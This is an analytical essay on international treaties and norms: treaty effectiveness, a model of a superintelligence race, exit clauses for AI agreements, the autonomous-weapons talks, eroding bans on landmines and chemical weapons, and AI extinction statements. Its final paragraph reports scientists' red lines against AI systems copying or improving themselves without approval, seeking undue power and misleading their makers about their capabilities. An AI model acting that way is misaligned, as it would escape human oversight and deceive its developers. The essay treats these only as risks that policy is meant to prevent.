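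Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help treaties work. By enforcement they mean penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. A binding treaty with inspectors ranks highest on the outcome scale, but inspectors can only discover violations, and governments must then be willing to punish them.

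The review also contains evidence against a purely rationalist account. Effects were largest in studies that measured them from signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force, when the legal obligations begin. Hoffman thinks treaties work mainly through socialization during the negotiations, much as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already decided to change their policy, in which case the apparent effect of the treaty would be due to that earlier decision.

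Such selection makes all of these findings uncertain. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, call it a very real problem in estimating what treaties do, but maintain that treaties can constrain the governments that join as well as reveal which ones were already willing to comply. Nearly every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with its members. Governments may also accept penalties only in treaties they intend to keep, which alone could make enforcement look effective.

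The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how much good the treaty did. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may lack rigorous studies, so finding no measurable effect does not prove that a treaty failed. An average for environmental treaties can also hide a success like the Montreal Protocol. Their advice that future treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort", except in trade and finance, therefore goes further than the evidence.

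### A moratorium on superintelligence

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes a common argument against limiting AI, that any state that stops will lose to a rival that continues. It models two self-interested states that could race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

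In the model, each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that does C in harm to each state.

Suppose two states are equally capable, the prize W is 1, and there is little uncertainty about how capability affects the race. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 percent of the time, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6. A state should therefore pause if its rival does and it considers the catastrophe more than about 1.6 times as bad as the prize is good. The formulas in the article's appendix also give the value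 of C at which a state should pause even if its rival races.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | Moderate (0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a coordination game like that of the ten states, and each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. Above 8.9 both pause even without trust. If one state is so far ahead that it would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and C is 2, it pauses while the weaker state races, because racing is the weaker state's only realistic chance of winning.

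A government that took the word "extinction" literally would set C far above 9. Whether it should pause would then depend mostly on the 15 percent. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. They argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing expert statements, opinion polls and several countries' safety institutes. But none of these measures how much a government would sacrifice, and founding an institute to test AI models requires a far smaller sacrifice than a pause.

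The "moratorium" in the model is also only a temporary pause. One of the two states always builds superintelligence in the end, and if both pause, the winner builds it without risk. The model therefore compares a careful race with a reckless one and cannot show whether states would accept a lasting ban. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, since real governments choose repeatedly, may disagree about C and have to win elections. They also note that more than two states could enter the race, which they expect would make pausing less attractive. The model has no inspectors, although a state in the coordination game has to know whether its rival has paused.

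### How an agreement on AI might end

Governments might also refuse an agreement because they can't see how they would get out of it. In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when signatories should relax or end their limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Finke assumes that NATO members and China agree to cap the computing power used to train an AI system, and that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. In this scenario, some countries outside the agreement could still build advanced AI, though they are much less capable than the signatories. The signatories cannot switch off one another's computers, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

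Finke examined nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that none defines when its purpose has been achieved and it should end. They mostly set rules for how a dissatisfied member can leave. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, may withdraw with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. In 2002, the United States used a similar clause to leave the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Paris Agreement requires a year's notice but no reason.

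A fixed end date for limits on AI is easy to verify, but it is unrelated to whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Governments could instead wait until harmful incidents stop, but somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. Finke thinks progress in safety research and in society's defences would be the best measure of the danger, but experts do not agree on how much progress is enough. Governments might also refuse to let a council of experts decide for them.

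Finke therefore recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it expire. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention on ozone, which left the concrete limits to a later protocol. Finke's proposal would instead set the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

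A signatory could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, and the signatories would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less.

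The proposal leaves a lot of power to the government that wants the agreement least. That government could end the limits after five years, without breaking any promise, by rejecting every set of conditions and then refusing an extension. The four-month notice period makes joining safer, but it also gives the remaining members little time to prepare for a rival that has left. In a coordination game, each member has less reason to keep to the limits if it expects another to leave.

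## Where wide support fails to produce a treaty: autonomous weapons

AI researchers began asking governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons a decade before the 2023 statement on extinction. These weapons select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. In October 2013, 272 computer scientists, engineers and roboticists from 37 countries signed a call for a ban, and thousands more signed an open letter in 2015. By 2026 about 130 states supported a treaty, but governments had not begun formal negotiations.

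### The researchers' letters

The Future of Life Institute released the 2015 letter on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 20,000 other people eventually signed it. They included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, and two people who would also sign the extinction statement, Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years, and predicted that if any major power developed them, others would follow. Because the weapons needed no rare materials and would be cheap to mass-produce, the signatories thought they would then become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach dictators and terrorists.

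The signatories wanted "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This proposal was much closer to a norm than the extinction statement because it specified a kind of weapon to forbid, though it left "offensive" and "meaningful" undefined. The signatories compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. The comparison was generous to the chemists, since the American Chemical Society had campaigned against the Geneva Protocol.

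In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed a second letter, organised by the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh. Unlike the first, it was addressed to the members of the Convention on Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments had failed to ban landmines. The founders asked governments to prevent an arms race and "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". They did not use the word "ban", though newspapers reported the letter as a call for one. They also complained that the first meeting of a new expert group, due to open that week, had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their UN contributions.

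Neither letter put autonomous weapons on the official agenda, because members of the convention had already agreed in November 2013 to discuss them and first met to do so in May 2014. The 2013 call preceded that decision, but only by a month. The researchers' wording also suggests campaigners' influence, since they adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 had introduced in 2013.

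### How the subject reached Geneva

The political scientist Charli Carpenter followed the early history in *"Lost" Causes* (2014), which examines why campaigners take up some problems and ignore others. She argues that a few large, well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups and governments look to them to learn which causes are serious. The gatekeepers consider how much harm a problem does, but also whether it fits their existing work, who is raising it and what other leading organisations are doing.

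In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey and three colleagues founded a committee to press for limits on autonomous weapons. It was hard to win support because the weapons had no victims yet and sounded like science fiction, and the large disarmament organisations mostly stayed away. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and the following April it helped to launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Governments agreed to hold talks seven months later.

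This suggests that the researchers needed a gatekeeper more than additional signatures. They still supplied the idea, and their technical standing made it easier for an organisation to risk its reputation over a weapon nobody had seen.

The talks moved slowly after that. Members held three years of informal meetings, set up the expert group at their 2016 review conference and endorsed eleven broad principles in 2019. The group is open to every member, so its experts are mostly diplomats and officials. Its 2023 mandate, published by UNODA, was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Members could therefore work on the content for three years without agreeing whether it would be legally binding.

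Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. Austria led a series of resolutions there. The vote counts below come from the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every UN member has a vote.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
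| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the expert group's text, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of an instrument by the convention's members |

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* announced the latest result. Successive resolutions have made more demanding requests without losing many votes, but the United States, which voted for the first, opposed the last two. In 2026 Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus joined it in voting no, and China abstained. None of these resolutions obliges any state to negotiate.

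### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the convention's 128 members met at a conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November, to decide what to do next. In a video message, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He had been calling since 2023 for a treaty by the end of 2026.

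Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates kept talking informally to get around Russia's veto, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026). They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 sets out the rival proposals and the result in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), its account of the conference documents.

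| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Draft circulated at the conference | A new binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

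Members reached the deal at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News. The word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision. The group will recommend in its 2028 report whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol, and it must agree on that recommendation by consensus too.

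Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" on the same day that Stop Killer Robots expressed disappointment. The mandate does make some progress, since the group will now draft an instrument, whereas before it only listed what one might contain. But any member that could block a treaty in November will still be able to do so in 2028.

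### Half the world's states and no cascade

Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters also put the number at around 100, in a report that The Jerusalem Post ran as *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The higher figure of 130 comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), published by the campaign's monitoring project, Automated Decision Research. It includes every state that has expressed general support since the monitoring began, even some outside the convention. A more demanding test is whether a government would start negotiating from the expert group's text. The project counted 46 states that would at the end of 2025 and 76 by September 2026. Of those 76, 70 belonged to the convention, a majority of its members.

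On any of these counts, support is above the third of all states at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm might tip. It has also grown quickly, since Human Rights Watch counted only 30 governments in favour of a ban in 2020, though a ban is a stricter demand than a binding instrument. This looks rather like a cascade among countries that don't build the weapons, but support has not spread to most of those that do. Stanciuc relays diplomats' reports that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, while France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. By contrast, Britain and France changed sides on landmines within weeks of each other in 1997.

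Under the consensus rule, a single objection among the 128 members blocks a proposal, whether 70 or all 127 of the others support it. Even if each member had only a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the rest, a proposal would pass only about 28 percent of the time (0.99^128).

The rule also affects what supporters ask for. Governments that oppose a treaty can hold out longer because they lose nothing if a conference collapses, while supporters lose the talks themselves. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

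### Antipreneurs

Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons are what the political scientist Alan Bloomfield calls "antipreneurs", actors who defend an existing norm against a new one. In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2016), he thought scholars had paid too much attention to the people promoting new norms, and that defenders usually have the easier job. The existing rule has legal standing and habit behind it, challengers have to prove that it is inadequate, and in many institutions defenders only have to block the change.

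In Geneva, opponents of a treaty could begin by disputing the definition of an autonomous weapon. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using such weapons, but defined them as lethal systems that nobody could switch off, that killed indiscriminately and that could learn to do more than their makers intended. Few generals would want a weapon like that, so the ban would have restricted China little. British doctrine at the time used the word "autonomous" only for machines that could understand a commander's broader intent, and no such machine existed.

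This argument is now harder to sustain. In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, a first step towards possible treaty talks, according to an AFP report published by Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The definition covers systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, but excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

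Opponents also say that existing law is enough. In a paper for the November conference, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document because governments could put it into practice at once and revise it as technology changed. This argument is serious because the laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a computer picks the target, and a more accurate weapon might kill fewer bystanders.

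The Red Cross replies that general principles leave too much open. It wants treaty bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict, with restrictions on the rest. The September text contains neither ban. Under it, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit where, for how long and against which kinds of target they operate, and make it possible to deactivate them where feasible. It also states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The Red Cross complained that the text mostly restates existing law and omits the ban on unpredictable weapons despite broad support for it. The appeal to existing law has thus influenced the text's content as well as slowing its progress.

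A state can delay a treaty without arguing against it. Russia forced a session of the expert group into informal meetings in March 2022 by refusing to accept the agenda, and the American proposal of 2026 would have postponed the final report until the next review conference in 2031. Delay matters more for autonomous weapons than for most subjects because armies are learning to use them in the meantime. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone has an obvious advantage. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, such drones have struck targets in a few conflicts, though their use is not yet widespread. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Governments found it easy to ban gas shells in 1899 because nobody had any, and a ban on autonomous weapons becomes harder as armies acquire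 them.

### Comparison with earlier campaigns

Consensus does not always prevent a ban. In 1995 members of the same convention adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in war. It had 111 parties in May 2026. The United States had opposed it at first but changed its policy. But armies gave up very little under the protocol, because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

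In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the killer robots campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They concluded that the campaign had copied its successful predecessors too closely. A treaty can describe a landmine, a physical object that people can photograph, more easily than autonomy, a function that engineers can add to many different weapons. A software update could make a remotely controlled drone autonomous. Earlier campaigners could also show the public amputees, while campaigners against killer robots had to warn about future harm.

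Rosert and Sauer also doubted the campaign's reliance on the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because that argument weakens if the technology improves. They would put more weight on human dignity, the idea that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, however accurately it does so. They would have a treaty require human control over the use of force instead of banning a category of weapon.

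The suggestion about control has held up well. Campaigners and the Red Cross now propose a mix of bans and restrictions, and the September text consists mostly of requirements on human users. The dignity argument is harder to assess, because it would still apply if sensors improved but may not persuade a defence ministry that expects autonomous weapons to save its soldiers' lives. Better campaigning would not have removed Russia's veto either.

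### A treaty outside the convention

Supporters could stop seeking consensus and negotiate a treaty in another forum. Canada did this for landmines, and Norway did it for cluster munitions, which 107 states agreed to ban in Dublin in 2008. Supporters could also take a treaty to the UN General Assembly. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013, its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

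Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have enough states behind them to use either method. They could include the two bans the Red Cross wants, and they would no longer have to weaken each draft to keep Russia in the talks. Adam Bower's work on landmines suggests that such a treaty could also affect states that refused to join. Members could refuse to buy or export the weapons, which might slow their spread to militias and police forces, as the 2015 signatories feared would happen.

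The objection to a treaty is that the main producers would not join. 日本時事新聞 argues from Japan's position that a treaty without North Korea, Russia, China and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours. This objection is more serious than it was for landmines, because clearing mines protects a country's own people even if other countries keep theirs, while a country that gives up autonomous drones may have to fight an enemy that still has them. Some of the 130 supporters might therefore hesitate to sign, especially those with a dangerous neighbour or an alliance with the United States.

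An outside treaty would probably do more to establish that machines should not hunt people than to limit the arsenals of the countries best able to build such machines. But Russia and the United States, which have at least accepted a common description of the weapons in Geneva, might abandon that work if the others left. The November decision gives supporters a reason to wait until 2028. If the expert group cannot agree then on whether its instrument should be binding, supporters will have less to lose by going to the General Assembly, but armies will have had two more years to grow dependent on the weapons.

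## How adopted norms weaken

Governments that have accepted a norm can still break it, reinterpret it or abandon it, even when it is part of a binding treaty. Five European countries left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026, Syria used poison gas after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle of norms ends when people stop debating a norm, and it has no stage for a norm that people begin to debate again.

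### Disputes over application and validity

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that the effect of a dispute on a norm depends on what the dispute is about, whereas many scholars had treated any open dispute as a sign of decay. In a dispute over application, governments accept the rule but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. Such disputes are normal because drafters can't foresee every case, and settling one makes the rule more precise. In a dispute over validity, a government denies that the rule ought to bind states at all. If enough others agree, violations become common and people eventually stop calling them violations.

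A dispute over how to apply a norm can help by clarifying what the norm covers. In 2005, UN members endorsed the "responsibility to protect", which requires states to protect their people from genocide and similar crimes, and other states to step in if they fail. When Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after a cyclone in 2008, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to invoke it. Other governments disagreed, and the dispute made it clearer that the norm does not cover natural disasters unless the government itself is causing mass harm.

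The ban on commercial whaling, by contrast, weakened. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982, and by the end of the decade no country was whaling commercially. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, the dispute then shifted from how to apply the ban to whether it was legitimate. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a book that compares six norms, including the bans on torture and the slave trade, reaches the same conclusion about the two kinds of dispute.

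The theory's account of what causes norms to weaken is less certain. A government may attack a norm's validity because it has already decided to break it, in which case the argument is a symptom of the norm's decay rather than its cause. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also accept that constant violation can destroy a norm that nobody argues against.

Researchers therefore need several signs of a norm's strength. Compliance is the most obvious, but Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, criticise scholars for relying on it too heavily. Finnemore and Sikkink, like Jurkovich, recognise a norm by violators' excuses and other governments' reactions, and these signs also help show whether the norm is still strong. Domestic law matters too, because a leader who wants to break a rule may first have to persuade a parliament or a court.

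### Landmines after the invasion of Ukraine

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine ban, and Finland's prime minister recommended the same in April. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before. The five withdrawals reduced membership from 166 to 161. Lebanon then joined, bringing it to the 162 reported in MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

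The departing governments blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and promised to keep obeying the general laws of war. In its official notice, *Estonia* (United Nations, 2025), the Estonian government called its withdrawal "a limited and proportionate response" and said the treaty's humanitarian aims were still relevant. But the treaty forbids mines under any circumstances, so a government that wants an exception for a dangerous neighbour is disputing the central rule, not just its application.

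Latvia also disputed the military argument for the ban. In its notice, *Latvia* (United Nations, 2025), the country said that mines add to its defences in a way that "cannot be replaced by alternative solutions". The 1996 Red Cross study had found little military value in them. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a paper from an Estonian defence think tank, cites newer evidence from 2023, when Russian troops behind more than 800 kilometres of fortifications, including dense minefields, helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive. However, the paper's argument also covers anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, so it does not show how much the banned mines contributed. Even so, campaigners who had argued that mines were nearly useless were in a weaker position once officers came to believe otherwise.

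The treaty's withdrawal clause probably affected when members left. A member that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice ends cannot leave until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted to keep members bound in wartime, but Delval and Rogers point out that the clause also gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave while they were at peace.

Ukraine was already at war, so it declared the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention suspended from 17 July 2025. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) explains this as an attempt at reciprocity, since Russia has never joined the treaty and uses the mines. Ukraine relied on a rule of treaty law that allows suspension after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Delval and Rogers find this argument hard to accept, because the treaty exists to restrain armies at war.

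The other members rejected the suspension in Geneva that December. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among those that had formally objected, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. The meeting's final report affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Their rejection made the rule clearer, as Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would predict, but there is no sign that it changed Ukraine's conduct. Ukraine did not attend, and UN News (2025) had already reported indications of new Ukrainian mine use, apparently including mines dropped by drones.

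Members reacted more mildly to the five lawful withdrawals. Their report expressed "regret", which New Zealand, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama considered too weak. Canada, which leads a NATO force in Latvia, also expressed regret but blamed Russia.

The ban has also lost influence over the United States, whose restraint had been good evidence for Adam Bower's view that a treaty can affect states outside it. In late 2024 President Biden agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographical limits on American use. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again.

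Casualty figures are a poor measure of these changes. Mines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that half of these casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602). Neither country had joined the ban, and many of Syria's victims were civilians returning to land where the fighting had ended. The Baltic states plan to lay anti-personnel mines only if they are attacked, so their withdrawal may not injure anyone for years, if ever.

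### Chemical weapons and the politics of blame

In November 2025 the head of the OPCW told members that investigators had documented chemical weapons use in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain in recent years (OPCW, 2025). In Iraq, the Islamic State group used mustard gas. In Malaysia, assassins killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader with the nerve agent VX in 2017. In Salisbury, England, in 2018, Russian agents poisoned a former spy with Novichok, and a woman later died after handling a perfume bottle they had thrown away. Russia denied involvement.

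Syria's government carried out the largest attacks. In August 2013, its sarin-filled rockets killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It then attacked with chlorine, and later with sarin again.

In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint team with the OPCW to find out who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed Syria for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate that autumn. No state has a veto at the OPCW, and in June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame itself. Its investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for a chlorine attack that killed 43 people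 in Douma.

These findings had limited consequences. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights and its right to hold office in April 2021, as FDD (2025), an American think tank, recounts. The United States had already bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, three other sites in 2018. None of this made President Assad give up his remaining weapons. Syria began to cooperate fully only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

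Assad's government denied the gas attacks throughout, and Russia said that rebels had staged some of them. Neither claimed that a government fighting for survival was entitled to use gas. The dispute was therefore about facts, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's two categories do not cover disputes of that kind. It left the rule against using gas intact but gave Syria's allies an excuse to obstruct investigators.

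Ukraine's allegations follow the same pattern. Ammon News' *Enforcing Accountability for Violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention* cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of more than 10,640 Russian attacks with hazardous chemicals between February 2023 and August 2025. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russian drones drop tear gas grenades to force soldiers out of shelters. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare.

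The OPCW has confirmed tear gas in samples from the front but has not said who used it. In November 2026, at Ukraine's request, it published a Ukrainian investigation that blames Russian troops for an attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the investigation, while Russia's envoy said it relied on a fabricated social media post.

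Russia has also accused Ukraine, telling the OPCW that Ukrainian forces used chloropicrin, a choking agent, in January and April 2026, according to the Russian state media report *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026). Ukraine has denied using chemical weapons or tear gas in battle. Both governments could have argued that tear gas is too mild to count as a chemical weapon, as American officials did during the Vietnam War, but both have denied using it.

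Russia has failed three years in a row to win election to the OPCW's Executive Council, which Ukraine (2026) attributes to Russia's violations. But Russia's veto protects it from Security Council sanctions, and the OPCW has no power to impose a comparable penalty on a major military power.

### The American withdrawals on climate

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 after Joe Biden became president, and left again on 27 January 2026. These changes followed American elections, and no foreign threat or new scientific finding explains them.

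President Trump's objections to the Paris Agreement became more radical over time. In 2017 he complained that it was unfair to American workers and offered to negotiate better terms, so he was mostly disputing how to share the burden. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that climate change was "the greatest con job" in the world. He was now disputing the norm's validity, because governments would have no duty to cut emissions if the danger were not real.

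In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the IPCC and the 1992 framework convention. No country had left the convention before. Rejoining it may be harder than rejoining the Paris Agreement was, because American presidents have treated the Paris Agreement as needing no Senate vote. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rely on that approval to rejoin.

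When the second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect, no other government had given notice to leave. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, called his negotiators home from the UN climate talks in November 2024 and considered leaving the agreement, but Argentina stayed in. In 2017, the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, had responded to Trump by calling the agreement "irreversible".

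Membership in the Paris Agreement may make the norm look stronger than it is. Because there are no penalties for missed targets, a government can do little and remain a member with almost no consequences. Fewer than twenty members submitted their new pledges by the February 2025 deadline. American pressure also delayed a climate measure without leading any country to withdraw. In October 2025, after the United States had threatened supporters of a charge on ships' emissions with tariffs and visa restrictions, members of the International Maritime Organization voted 57 to 49 to postpone the charge for a year.

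### Inspectors, domestic law and stigma

Domestic law gave the least protection. Estonia's parliament passed the act withdrawing from the mine ban eleven weeks after the defence ministers' recommendation. Ukraine's constitution makes treaties part of national law, but 299 of the 334 members of parliament present voted to suspend the mine ban and none voted against, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*. A statute can restrain a leader who lacks parliament's support, but these leaders had it. American climate rules lasted a little longer because officials had to follow a formal procedure to repeal them. In February 2026, a year into Trump's second term, the Environmental Protection Agency revoked the 2009 finding it had used as the basis for its limits on greenhouse gases from cars.

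Inspectors did better, although they could not stop a determined violator. They removed most of the chemicals Syria could have used to repeat the Ghouta attack, and their evidence made Syria's denials less believable. They would have been of little use against withdrawals from the landmine treaty, because those governments withdrew openly.

The stigma against gas has lasted best, at least in the positions governments are willing to defend. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all believe that Russia is using banned chemicals as well as mines in Ukraine. They left the mine ban, but none of them has asked for the right to use gas, so the threat from Russia alone cannot explain which norm they abandoned. Part of the reason may be that gas has carried a stigma for more than a century, whereas Finland and Poland joined the mine ban only in 2012. But their generals also think that mines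 would slow a Russian invasion, and few would expect the same of gas against troops with masks. This comparison cannot show how long the stigma would last if gas became as useful to them as mines.

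## What AI extinction statements have led to since 2023

Since 2023, expert warnings about the risk of extinction from AI have contributed to summits, testing institutes, scientific reports and declarations by heads of government. None of these rose above the third outcome level, which covers advisory bodies and non-binding texts. Governments have not yet adopted a binding rule on this risk.

### What the experts asked for

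On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

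The letter met Jurkovich's requirements for a norm better than most declarations do, since it specified who should stop, what they should stop doing and for how long. No leading laboratory paused. Each would have lost ground by stopping alone, and Musk himself began planning a new AI company in the months after ChatGPT's release (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act replied to the pause letter with a letter of their own. They found parts of the original too alarming but agreed with its main message, and they asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on AI.

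The heads of three AI laboratories signed the one-sentence statement published in May 2023, which did not include the earlier pause letter's demand that laboratories pause their work. None of the three had signed that letter.

Chinese and Western scientists began a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, was one of the conveners. In Oxford in October 2023, the scientists called for coordinated action on safety research and governance. In Beijing the following March, they said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these.

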